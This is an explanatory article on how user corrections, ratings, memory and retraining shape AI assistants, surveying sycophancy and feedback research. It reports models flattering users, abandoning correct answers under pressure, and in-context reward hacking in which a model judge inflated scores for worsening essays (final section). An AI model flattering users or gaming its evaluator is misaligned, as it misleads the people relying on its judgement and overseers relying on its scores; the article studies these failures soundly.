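# How User Corrections and Rewards Shape AI Behaviour Over Time

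## Where a user's correction goes

Users of AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini react to the answers they get by rephrasing a request, pointing out a mistake, clicking a thumbs-up, or giving up and closing the window. Some of these reactions change what the assistant writes later, for the same person or for everyone who uses it. Users then react to the changed answers, which creates a feedback loop.

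A correction is a message or edit in which a user tells the assistant that an answer was wrong or unwanted, or shows what the answer should have been. A user signal is anything a user does that a developer can read as approval or disapproval, including a correction, a rating, a complaint or the decision to keep an edit.

Suppose a user pastes a draft essay into an assistant and asks for a critique. The assistant calls the essay compelling and suggests one change to the last sentence. Pleased, the user clicks the thumbs-up. Later she rereads the draft, notices that its second half contradicts its first, and types "be more critical" in the same conversation. She has now sent two conflicting signals about the same answer. What each signal can change depends on how the assistant works.

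### How developers build an assistant

An assistant runs on a language model, a program that takes text and calculates what is likely to come next, piece by piece. The result depends on the text and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training that do not change while the model answers.

Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly to improve the model's predictions of a vast body of text. *Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) lists Wikipedia, books, newspapers, academic papers and a large part of the web as examples of this text. The resulting model can complete a sentence but is poor at conversation.

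OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company does next. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. An example might pair a request for a critique with the comments a good editor would send back. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update to the weights makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. OpenAI bases the ratings on several "reward signals", including whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users.

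People cannot grade every response in a training run, so developers often train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of human judgements and use it to score the rest. Its score is a measurable proxy for what the developers want. If the people who made those judgements preferred pleasant critiques to probing ones, the reward model will tend to score pleasant critiques higher, and training will lead the main model to write more of them.

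This is one cause of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user in ways that make a response less accurate or its judgement less sound. The four-line critique of an essay that contradicts itself is a mild case. OpenAI also uses the word for worse behaviour, such as validating a user's doubts, fuelling anger or urging impulsive actions.

### Three places a correction can act

"Be more critical" first changes the context, the text a model reads before answering. The context holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any notes the product inserts from earlier conversations. Willison describes each reply as the output of a function whose input is the whole conversation plus the newest message. The correction becomes part of that input, so the next critique changes within seconds, but the model's weights stay the same. The correction applies only to this conversation,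 so the user can undo it by opening a new chat. In a very long chat, it can also drop out with the other early messages, because a model can take in only so much text at once.

If Willison's description is complete, the thumbs-up here has no effect on the next critique, because the click isn't added to the conversation.

Memory carries a correction beyond the current conversation, because the product stores notes about a user and adds them to the context of later conversations. If the assistant saves the note "wants blunt criticism of her writing", an essay she shares next month will get a blunt critique in the first reply, though nobody has retrained the model. OpenAI compares memory to custom instructions, the standing directions that a user can write for ChatGPT, because the product may add relevant information from past conversations to new ones. A saved correction can affect any of this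 user's later conversations, but not those of other users.

In principle, the user can undo a memory by deleting it, but in ChatGPT this may take more than one deletion. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are separate from the chat history, so deleting the essay conversation does not necessarily delete the note saved from it. OpenAI advises users to delete both, and to remove the information from any files or connected apps where it also appears. The "Don't mention this again" option only makes future references less frequent and leaves the source in place.

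Corrections change the model's weights more slowly than anything else, but those changes reach the most people. A developer collects signals from many users, trains the model further and releases the result. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, in roughly the first year after launch, so feedback takes weeks or months to have an effect. The new weights then serve everyone, including people who have never asked for a critique. The overall pattern of ratings shapes the model, and one thumbs-up among millions makes little difference.

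Ratings can also influence which model a company releases, even when they aren't used in training. Before a release, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their usage patterns. OpenAI may then release a flattering model to everyone because it did well in this test.

Only the developer can undo a change to the weights, by training again or restoring an older version. When OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update in April 2025, it changed the system prompt (the instructions it places in the context of every conversation) on a Sunday night, then took about 24 hours to restore the earlier model. A user cannot undo such a change by opting out of training. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* says that the data of users who opt out will remain in models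 already trained and in training runs already begun.

Information can also move between the three places. If the user's settings allow it, OpenAI may train its models on remembered information as well as chats, so a note saved as a private preference can become training material.

### The belief that complaining retrains the model

When a user tells an ordinary consumer chatbot it is wrong, the correction becomes part of the context and the model's weights stay the same. The better second answer comes from that changed context, although many people think the correction retrains the model on the spot. Willison had heard from people who spent weeks pasting information into ChatGPT, hoping to "train" a better bot. In response, he quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, who explained that tens of thousands of identical servers load the same model file, which never changes.

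One part of Willison's argument is out of date. In May 2024 he wrote that every new chat starts from a clean slate, with memory as a recent addition that stored a few short notes. ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, files and connected apps, so what a user tells it today may well affect its answer next week, though still through the context.

The mistake is easy to make because people do learn from single experiences, as the University of Sydney (2025) points out in an explainer. Memory features have made it easier still. In the 18 interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants thought memory meant further training on their chats, and others believed that nothing outlasts a single conversation. One wondered whether the company relabelled old chats and trained the model on them. Memory doesn't work that way, but a company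 may do roughly this with consumer chats for its next model. The participants were all between 19 and 27, so the interviews show that these beliefs exist but are little guide to how common they are.

Not knowing that a correction can be used in later training may be as common as believing that it changes the model instantly. Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 3,270 UK adults in 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* and found that most did not know that their data can be used to train models, or that they can opt out.

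Developers choose to keep a model's weights fixed, and some researchers are working on alternatives. Downes (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, comments on a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues, who built a model that adjusts its own weights and had it repair a deliberately broken version. The obstacle to doing this in a product is partly administrative. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) identifies "loss of certification" as the main drawback of continual learning, because the benchmark reports, the reviews by testers who try to make the model misbehave, and the external sign-offs all apply to one exact set of weights and have to be redone when those weights change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't mention this kind of on-the-spot learning in their policies on consumer chats.

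### What the companies may do with chats and ratings

Whether the essay conversation can reach the weights depends on the user's settings and on whether she rated the answer. OpenAI sets out its rules for consumers in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. As of mid to late 2026 they come to this:

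| Company and product | When chats may train models | What opting out covers | What a rating or other feedback can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | By default on personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts | New conversations | The entire conversation, even after opting out |
| Anthropic, Claude | When the user's setting allows it | New chats, and stored chats in future training runs | The entire conversation, which Anthropic keeps for up to five years |
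| Google, Gemini | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Future chats | With the setting off, the last 24 hours of chats, which Google keeps for up to three years |

The last column matters most for the feedback loop. If the user opted out of training long ago, her "be more critical" stays out of it, but a thumbs-up from her lets OpenAI or Anthropic use the whole exchange, including the draft essay. With Gemini, feedback on the critique could also include whatever else she had asked about since the previous day. This exception to the opt-out is easy to miss. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as updated on 13 March 2026, omits it, while the help-centre version of the same page included it in August.

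Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the new terms as giving users a choice, and existing users had to make one after 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) read the terms as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because they permit training unless the user disables it. She also noted that opting out does not cover conversations that users report through feedback or that Anthropic flags for safety review. Users who have never looked at the setting may want to check it.

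Each company has further exceptions. OpenAI has separate controls for voice and for its coding agent, Codex, and it may train on sessions in a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work even if the main switch is off. Google can turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services regardless of the user's settings. All three companies offer a temporary or incognito mode and do not use those chats to improve their models. If a ChatGPT user saves a temporary chat, however, it becomes an ordinary one.

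The default is the opposite for business customers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on their content unless they agree. But under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* for commercial products, rating an answer can count as agreement, so an employee who rates one may send the conversation for training. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can prevent this by switching off the rating buttons.

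These are permissions, and the companies do not disclose how many ratings they use or how much those ratings count. Ratings do sometimes affect a model's weights. OpenAI acknowledged that the update it withdrew in April 2025 had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal.

### Loops that reduce errors and loops that amplify them

In engineering, negative feedback counteracts a change, as when a thermostat switches off the heating in a room that gets too warm. Positive feedback amplifies a change, as when a microphone is held too close to its loudspeaker. A stream of thumbs-ups can drive either kind, because the terms don't refer to complaint and praise.

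If users mostly approve of thorough critiques and reject empty ones, training on their ratings makes thorough critiques more common. Complaints fall, and the feedback loop has reduced an error. But if most users, like the one with the essay, click the thumbs-up right after reading a compliment, training makes short, flattering critiques more common. Those get more approval, and the next round of training starts from a model that already flatters more. The training process is the same in both cases, and the outcome depends on whether approval rises when the answers get better.

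OpenAI considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but it has also found that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Memory can produce the same pattern for a single user. If the assistant saves a note that she likes encouragement, it may give her gentler critiques, and she may thank it for them. OpenAI has seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly. Feedback can also help or harm models that learn while in use. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when a small model learns from its users' feedback and when it gets worse.

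Corrections also take effect at different speeds. In a conversation, the response changes within seconds, and if "be more critical" produces invented faults, the user can say so in her next message. Feedback used in training takes months to change the model, and the person who clicked rarely sees what effect the click had. Google mitigates this by having human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge whether responses were poor or inaccurate, and suggest better ones. A reviewer who read the essay conversation could see that the praise was undeserved, whereas a system that counted only clicks would record the flattering critique as a success and miss the complaint that came ten minutes later.

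## What user reactions reveal about an answer

The user with the essay gave a thumbs-up and wrote "be more critical". Most people leave less feedback than that, and a developer can learn something different about the answer from each kind of reaction.

### Ratings and side-by-side choices

A thumbs-up is easy to count and applies to one particular answer, but it doesn't show why the user clicked it. A user may have clicked it because the suggestion was useful, because she enjoyed reading that her essay was compelling, or because the reply was short. An emoji, such as the Love reaction that Meta has used in training, conveys more warmth but also leaves the reason unknown.

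Users also disagree about what they are rating. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) tested a feedback tool with 13 eBay users. Even when a feature had generated a single item, participants disagreed on whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons referred to that item or to the whole feature. Some who had to report a more serious problem, such as a harmful response, skipped the buttons and searched the menus for another route, so a count of thumbs-downs can miss some of the worst answers. The team also inspected 40 products with AI features. In the 32 that collected feedback, requests for complaints were far more common than requests for praise.

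Few users rate the answers they get. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant and found ratings on 0.6% of turns. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) counted 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant, or 0.16%.

Some products show two answers and ask which is better. This removes the difference between generous and strict raters, since everyone has to pick one. But the choice only ranks the two answers, so if a user asks for a critique of an essay and both answers flatter it, the winner will be flattering too. Hong and colleagues add that people normally see one answer at a time, so their choices between two may not match their reactions in ordinary use.

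### What people type, change or leave alone

Written reactions are more common and more informative than thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. In the Google data, Nam and colleagues found approval or disapproval in the wording of about 8% of turns, more than 13 times the rate of these clicks.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, read 223 conversations and found 101 reactions to the previous answer. Users repeated or rephrased the request in 37 of these, said the answer was wrong in 31, asked for clarification in 24, and responded positively in only 9.

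A rephrased request suggests that the first answer missed something, and a developer can compare the two wordings to see what. But the first request may have been poorly worded, or the user may have changed her mind. Hong and colleagues counted 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrased ones in 40,000 sessions, compared with 65 dislikes.

Users can only complain about faults they notice, and a written complaint is most useful when it includes the correction. A developer who reads "You missed that the second half contradicts the first" learns what a better critique would contain, while "that's wrong" only shows that the critique failed. Of the 31 complaints in the 2024 study, 18 included a correction.

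Edits are more exact still, because if the user rewrites the assistant's text inside the product, a developer can see which words she replaced, though not whether she was fixing an error or following her own taste. If she pastes the text into a word processor to edit it, the developer sees only that she copied it. Copying suggests she had some use for the text, which is weak evidence that it was good. Hong and colleagues make the same point about sharing, since people share both answers they like and answers they want to complain about. Acceptance rates work well for code completion, where a programmer takes a suggestion or ignores it, but as Nam and colleagues note, a chat often contains nothing to accept.

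Silence is the hardest reaction to interpret. The user may be satisfied, may have given up, or may not have noticed a mistake. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite a sample of 100 conversations with a 2019 chatbot that contained 48 errors and only 11 reactions, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence of quality. Hong and colleagues tried using timing as a signal. They counted a "skim" when the user's next message came within 30 seconds and too soon for the answer's length, and found 756 skims.

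### An early comparison at eBay

Researchers were comparing ratings with behaviour before chatbots became common. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) studied eBay's Spanish translations of English product titles. Customers had given about 148,000 star ratings to 69,412 translated titles. When three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of those titles again, their scores did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). The experts barely agreed with one another either, so the translations were hard to rate. Training the translation model on the customers' ratings did not improve it, and random ratings worked just as well.

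The team then used clicks from searches in Spanish, for which eBay showed customers translated titles. They scored each clicked title by how well its words matched the query, reasoning that a good translation would use the customer's own terms. Training with this score raised the match with queries to 68.1%, from 63.2% for a model trained on similar logs without the score.

Clicks were a better signal than star ratings, but they mainly improved what they measured. The model's score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a reference translation, rose only from 34.4 to 34.5. The original model had scored 28.4, and most of the rise since then came from exposure to eBay product titles, without any feedback.

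### Extracting feedback from chat logs

Written reactions are scattered through ordinary conversations, so a developer has to find them before using them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, which appeared in its final form at the ACL conference in July 2026, automated the search. They used WildChat, a collection of logs from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. It includes 148,715 conversations with more than one exchange. The procedure has four steps:

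1. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks every user message against nine signs of satisfaction, such as praise or thanks, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for a revision or a remark about a factual error.
2. It summarises what the user wanted, based on those reactions.
3. The conversation up to the unsatisfactory answer becomes the prompt, and that answer becomes the rejected one.
4. GPT-4o writes a preferred answer to the same prompt, with the summary as its instructions and a reminder to keep the response safe.

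In the essay conversation, "be more critical" would count as a request for revision, so the short, flattering critique would become the rejected answer despite its thumbs-up. The preferred answer would be a harsher critique that the user has never seen, generated by GPT-4o as a prediction of what would have satisfied her.

In a second version of the dataset, the smaller model that will be trained writes both answers. Small models are worse at following the summary, so the team discards pairs in which the "preferred" answer does not match what the user wanted.

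Shi and colleagues report signs of user satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 12.8% of the conversations, with 27,711 dissatisfied messages and 8,186 satisfied ones. They checked GPT-4o's labels against expert annotations of 50 conversations. When GPT-4o marked a message as dissatisfied, it was right 83% of the time, but it found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages. The experts also often disagreed with each other about dissatisfaction, scoring 0.54 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

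Models trained on the resulting 20,281 pairs improved a lot. Microsoft's small Phi 3 model went from 15.4% to 32.4% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult technical questions. Most of that gain probably came from imitating GPT-4o, because Phi 3 also reached 30.5% when trained on answers that GPT-4o wrote and judged without user reactions. With Alibaba's Qwen 2, the version based on user feedback was slightly behind on two of the four measures, but it was clearly ahead when Qwen 2 wrote its own training answers, scoring 36.1% against 29.2% on Arena-Hard.

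### When the content of a complaint helps

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked at when users give feedback and whether its content is worth training on. They used WildChat and LMSYS, a set of conversations from a website where people compare anonymous models. In 109 conversations, they labelled every user message after the first.

User feedback was very common and nearly always negative, and it became more common as conversations went on. In WildChat, it appeared in 30 of 34 second messages and in 85 of 86 messages from the fifth onwards. In LMSYS, it appeared in 43 of 74 second messages and in 24 of 25 from the fifth onwards. The LMSYS figures are inflated because they come from conversations in which earlier researchers had already found feedback.

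The WildChat sample was small but random, and its rate is still far above the 12.8% that Shi and colleagues found in the same collection. Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions of "user feedback", which should accompany any quoted rate. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback, because it implies that the first plot was incomplete.

They also found that prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average. On inspection, they saw users praising a model for answering requests it should have refused. Training on praised answers would reward the model for answering such requests.

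For the training experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote answers that had drawn complaints. In one version it saw only the original request, and in the other it also saw the rejected answer and the complaint. The team then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the rewritten answers. These are the scores for the WildChat data:

| Training answers | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
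|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Rewrites that ignore the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Rewrites that use the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written by researchers. On WildBench, which has longer, more complex questions from real users, using the complaint gave worse results than ignoring it. Results with the LMSYS data were similar, except that Mistral gained nothing on MT-Bench.

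Liu and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Training on failures may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones. Alternatively, WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, and a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely.

The essay shows how the second could happen. The user's first message asked only for a critique, and she asked for a harsher one later. A model trained to answer the first message with the harsher critique learns to be harsh with people who never asked for it. An earlier workshop version, *Implicit User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, also reports that the usefulness of feedback depends largely on the quality of the user's first prompt.

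### The dispute over noise

Liu and colleagues concluded that user feedback is a noisy training signal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that the feedback is good and that AI judges fail to detect the improvement it brings.

They planted errors in strong answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping a cause and its effect. They then asked models to improve the answers, with or without a message explaining the mistake. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors without the message and 95.6% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 42.7% to 77.9%. Just saying that something was wrong also helped a little. On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen.

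The team then took the cases where only the model that had read the feedback fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better answer. In the real conversations, it chose the fixed answer 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen. The judge seemed to favour stylistic improvements over substantive corrections.

This could explain part of the 2025 result. Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of rewrite directly on LMSYS, and their reward model preferred the complaint-based one only 19% of the time. The figure rose to 48% when the model could also read the complaint. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4o often favoured the ordinary answer until they gave it a checklist of the user's wishes.

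The evidence from planted errors is strong, because human checkers mostly agreed with the automatic scoring (a kappa of 0.81). The evidence from real conversations is much weaker, because the kappa was 0.24 and the scoring measured whether an answer had addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. The 2026 study also trained no models, so it does not overturn the poor WildBench results. An AI judge also produced the WildBench scores and may have missed real improvements, but this has not been tested.

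Some of the noise comes from errors in detecting feedback. The detector that Liu and colleagues used was wrong about 39% of the messages it flagged in their fully labelled sample. Personal taste accounts for more. Before testing on real conversations, Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to remove complaints that would not apply to other users, such as a request for a vegan version of a pasta recipe, and kept only 47.9%. So a complaint can be very useful for fixing one person's answer, but about half the time it is a poor guide to answering other users.

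### Four sources of error

Ratings come from a small and unusual group. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), a study of a writing tool for learners of English, students rated about 3% of the comments they viewed. Of the 259 students who rated anything, 188 did so once, while the ten heaviest users gave a median of 18.5 ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs data from Claude, warns that people may be more likely to rate very good and very bad answers.

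The bias can also favour praise in one group of users and criticism in another. Likes made up 92% of the students' ratings, but the Google developers' messages were negative about seven times as often as they were positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest that the second pattern arises because users may get a better answer by correcting an assistant but gain nothing by thanking it.

Some people thank an assistant simply out of politeness. Nam and colleagues draw on research from the 1990s showing that people apply social norms to computers without thinking. Shi and colleagues treat thanks as a sign of satisfaction, and gratitude made up about 20% of the reasons their annotators gave for that label. Under the stricter labelling rules in *Learning through Discernment*, thanks for the effort rather than the result do not count as a clear verdict, and neither do sarcasm, settling for an answer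 or moving on without a word. "Thanks for looking at this" would therefore count as success under Shi and colleagues' rules but be set aside under the stricter ones. This difference matters most when a system trains on such labels automatically every night.

People also judge before they know the consequences. Hong and colleagues describe a dislike as an immediate reaction, and the user with the essay clicked thumbs-up before she had reread the draft. Her teacher might not judge it until weeks later, and the assistant's makers would probably never hear the result. Nam and colleagues compared early reactions with one later outcome, whether developers were still using the assistant in the following four weeks. The correlation was only 0.15, though people stop using a tool for many reasons.

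Finally, users see the answer but not how the system produced it. A user can't tell whether the assistant considered the second half of her essay, because a reply that calls the essay compelling looks the same either way. Nam and colleagues point out that someone may be pleased with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong, or annoyed by a correct one they don't understand. Careful reading does not fully solve this. The annotators who checked repaired answers for Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 study, including a specialist in code and mathematics, said they could not rule out that the repairs had introduced new errors.

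## How prompts and corrections shape a single conversation

When the user types "be more critical", her message joins the context and changes how likely each possible reply is. That probability can be written like this:

P(next reply | instructions, first message, first reply, …, newest message)

The vertical bar means "given". With fixed weights, only the text to the right of the bar can change the probability. That text includes the model's earlier replies and the user's reactions to them, which together are evidence of what she wants.

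If the user in the essay conversation reads that her essay is compelling and writes, "Love this, thank you! Now do my introduction," the context then contains a short compliment, a delighted reaction and a request for more, so another short compliment is a likely reply. If she instead writes, "You missed that my second half contradicts my first. Check whether every paragraph supports the opening claim," the context contains a critique that she rejected, a fact about the essay and a test to apply, so the reply is likely to go through the draft paragraph by paragraph.

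Researchers have tested corrections and challenges in detail, but few have measured the effect of typed praise alone. The first dialogue is therefore a plausible prediction, while experiments support the second.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tests whether models give in to users to gain their approval. The researchers gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 factual questions that the model had already answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong answer, and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts and reference works more often than the user, and followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better track record. Telling the model that the user would see its answer, rather than only a private grader, made little difference.

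On factual questions, these models seem to treat a user's claim as evidence and often give it too much weight. With essays, which have no single correct answer, a tendency to please the user may matter more.

### Earlier replies that stay in view

When a user corrects a model, the earlier answer stays in the conversation and can still affect later replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead". The model switched methods but carried over a setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. The researchers call this "context pollution". Without the earlier reply in its context, the model wrote correct code. Across four models, replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping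 the full text, partly because 36.4% of follow-up messages made sense on their own.

Removing everything the model has written is riskier. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged" in 2,973 finished conversations with five models, then had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. On tasks with a pass or fail result, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped most when the model had to call software tools, and it made coding results worse.

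Some of those results would have changed anyway, because a second attempt often comes out differently. The team checked this on 40 conversations with the small model Qwen3-14B, and blanking the old replies worked clearly better than simply trying again. But they had selected those conversations for the check, so the size of the gain is a poor guide to ordinary use.

### When requirements arrive late

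"Be more critical" is also a requirement that the user could have stated at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) measured what happens when a user gives requirements gradually. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long a boy needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how quickly they melt.

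The experiment tested 15 models on six kinds of task, running each conversation ten times for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. When the models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, they scored on average 39% lower than when they received it all at once. When the team put all the pieces into a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording needed to split the instruction explains little of the drop.

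Most of the loss was in reliability. The models' score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. Models tended to offer a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on those guesses even after the user had supplied the facts. Reminders helped somewhat. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when given the full instruction and 59.1 when given it in pieces. Repeating all earlier pieces in every message raised the lower score to 65.3, and one recap at the end raised it to 76.6.

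Newer models still have this problem. When Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' follow-up questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 afterwards, though a patient's second question may be harder than the first.

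The cause is disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that the models misread what the user means rather than losing ability. A training experiment by Chen, Wu and Leskovec, reported in *Found in Conversation* (2026), fits this view. They trained small models to answer piecemeal requests the way they already answered complete ones, and the models reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which tested systems that look up documents, also found at least one model whose performance barely dropped, so the drop, though common, is not inevitable in conversation.

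### "Are you sure?"

The simulated users in those tests add information without telling the model it is wrong, but in another kind of test the user only objects. *Are You Sure?* (2023) asked models a question, then challenged their answers with that phrase or a close variant. Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, changed 65.5% of its correct answers, and its accuracy fell by 13.7 points.

More recent figures are lower. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4–11% of their answers after a bare "Are you sure?" and 15–34% when the user asserted something false.

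A challenge can also lead a model to fix a wrong answer, which many of these tests don't count. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects on multiple-choice questions, and found that the result depends on how much the model may write before it settles on a final answer. Length here is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

| Model and reply limit | Correct answers abandoned | Wrong answers fixed | Change in accuracy |
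|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |

Suppose a model first answers a share *a* of questions correctly. When challenged, it abandons a share *k* of its correct answers and fixes a share *c* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy then changes by (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, so a challenge raises accuracy when *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*). For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that threshold is about 76%. The model started at 66%, so its accuracy rose.

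The formula also shows why the same habit can hurt a stronger model, which has more correct answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. Lee tested only models with up to 8 billion weights, so the break-even points of large commercial assistants are unknown.

### Pressure over many turns

Users can also keep objecting, which Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025) studied in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*. Their benchmark, SYCON Bench, put 17 models through five rounds of pressure. In its debate setting, the model defends an assigned position while the user repeats the same sentence of disagreement. The main measure is the average round in which the model first gives way, so higher scores are better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 4.97 and GPT-4o 4.67, while the small Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.83.

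GPT-4o did much worse, scoring 1.23, when the user's question assumed a stereotype without stating it and the user defended it in later messages. So a model that keeps its position in an open argument may still accept an unstated premise.

However, SYCON Bench rewards stubbornness. *FIGS* (2026), a later test of sycophancy, points out that the benchmark's user never gives a valid reason to change position, so a model that ignores good arguments gets the same score as one that resists bad ones.

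Testing only first replies can also miss flattery that appears later. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 models continue real conversations and checked their replies for faults such as a flattering tone. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 flattered far more often in these conversations than in opening replies. The gap was smaller for Opus 5.5. Even the best model, Grok 4.7, failed 20.1% of the checks, and GPT-6 Astra failed 24.0%. The judge was a Claude model, so the ranking warrants some caution.

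A long context can change a model's stated opinions too. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests, had pairs of models debate them for ten rounds, and then repeated the questions. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 24.9%. When one model instead tried to persuade the other, GPT-5's figure rose to 72.7%.

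Models also shifted when they were only reading and nobody was trying to persuade them, but the effect was smaller. Grok 4 shifted on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts, while GPT-5 shifted on only 1.7% after doing its own web research. In tasks where choosing a tool implied taking a side, the models' choices also shifted, though not always by the same amount as their answers.

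Changing an answer in response to an argument is not necessarily a mistake, and the study measured changes in answers without testing whether the new ones were better. Still, a user who pastes several one-sided sources into a chat before asking for a critique of her political essay may get a different assessment than she would in a new chat.

### Higher scores for worse essays

Reward hacking means getting a high reward without serving the reward's purpose. The term usually refers to training, but in-context reward hacking can happen within one conversation when a model keeps revising its work to satisfy feedback. The model's weights stay the same, but its behaviour changes in response to the drafts and comments that build up in the conversation.

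Sometimes the score rises while a side effect gets worse. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, cite another team's experiment in which a model rewrote tweets to attract more engagement and made them more toxic. They themselves studied a simpler failure, in which the score rises but the work does not improve.

The experiment used 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and suggested changes. Another copy rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. People with a background in the humanities scored the drafts against the same rubric, seeing one draft at a time.

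The judge gave the revised essays much higher scores than people did, and the human scores fell for the final draft. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A third copy of GPT-3.5, which was given each draft without the conversation, produced scores close to the human ones. The inflated scores therefore came from the shared history and not just from using a model as judge. When the writer and judge were given different amounts of that history, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant.

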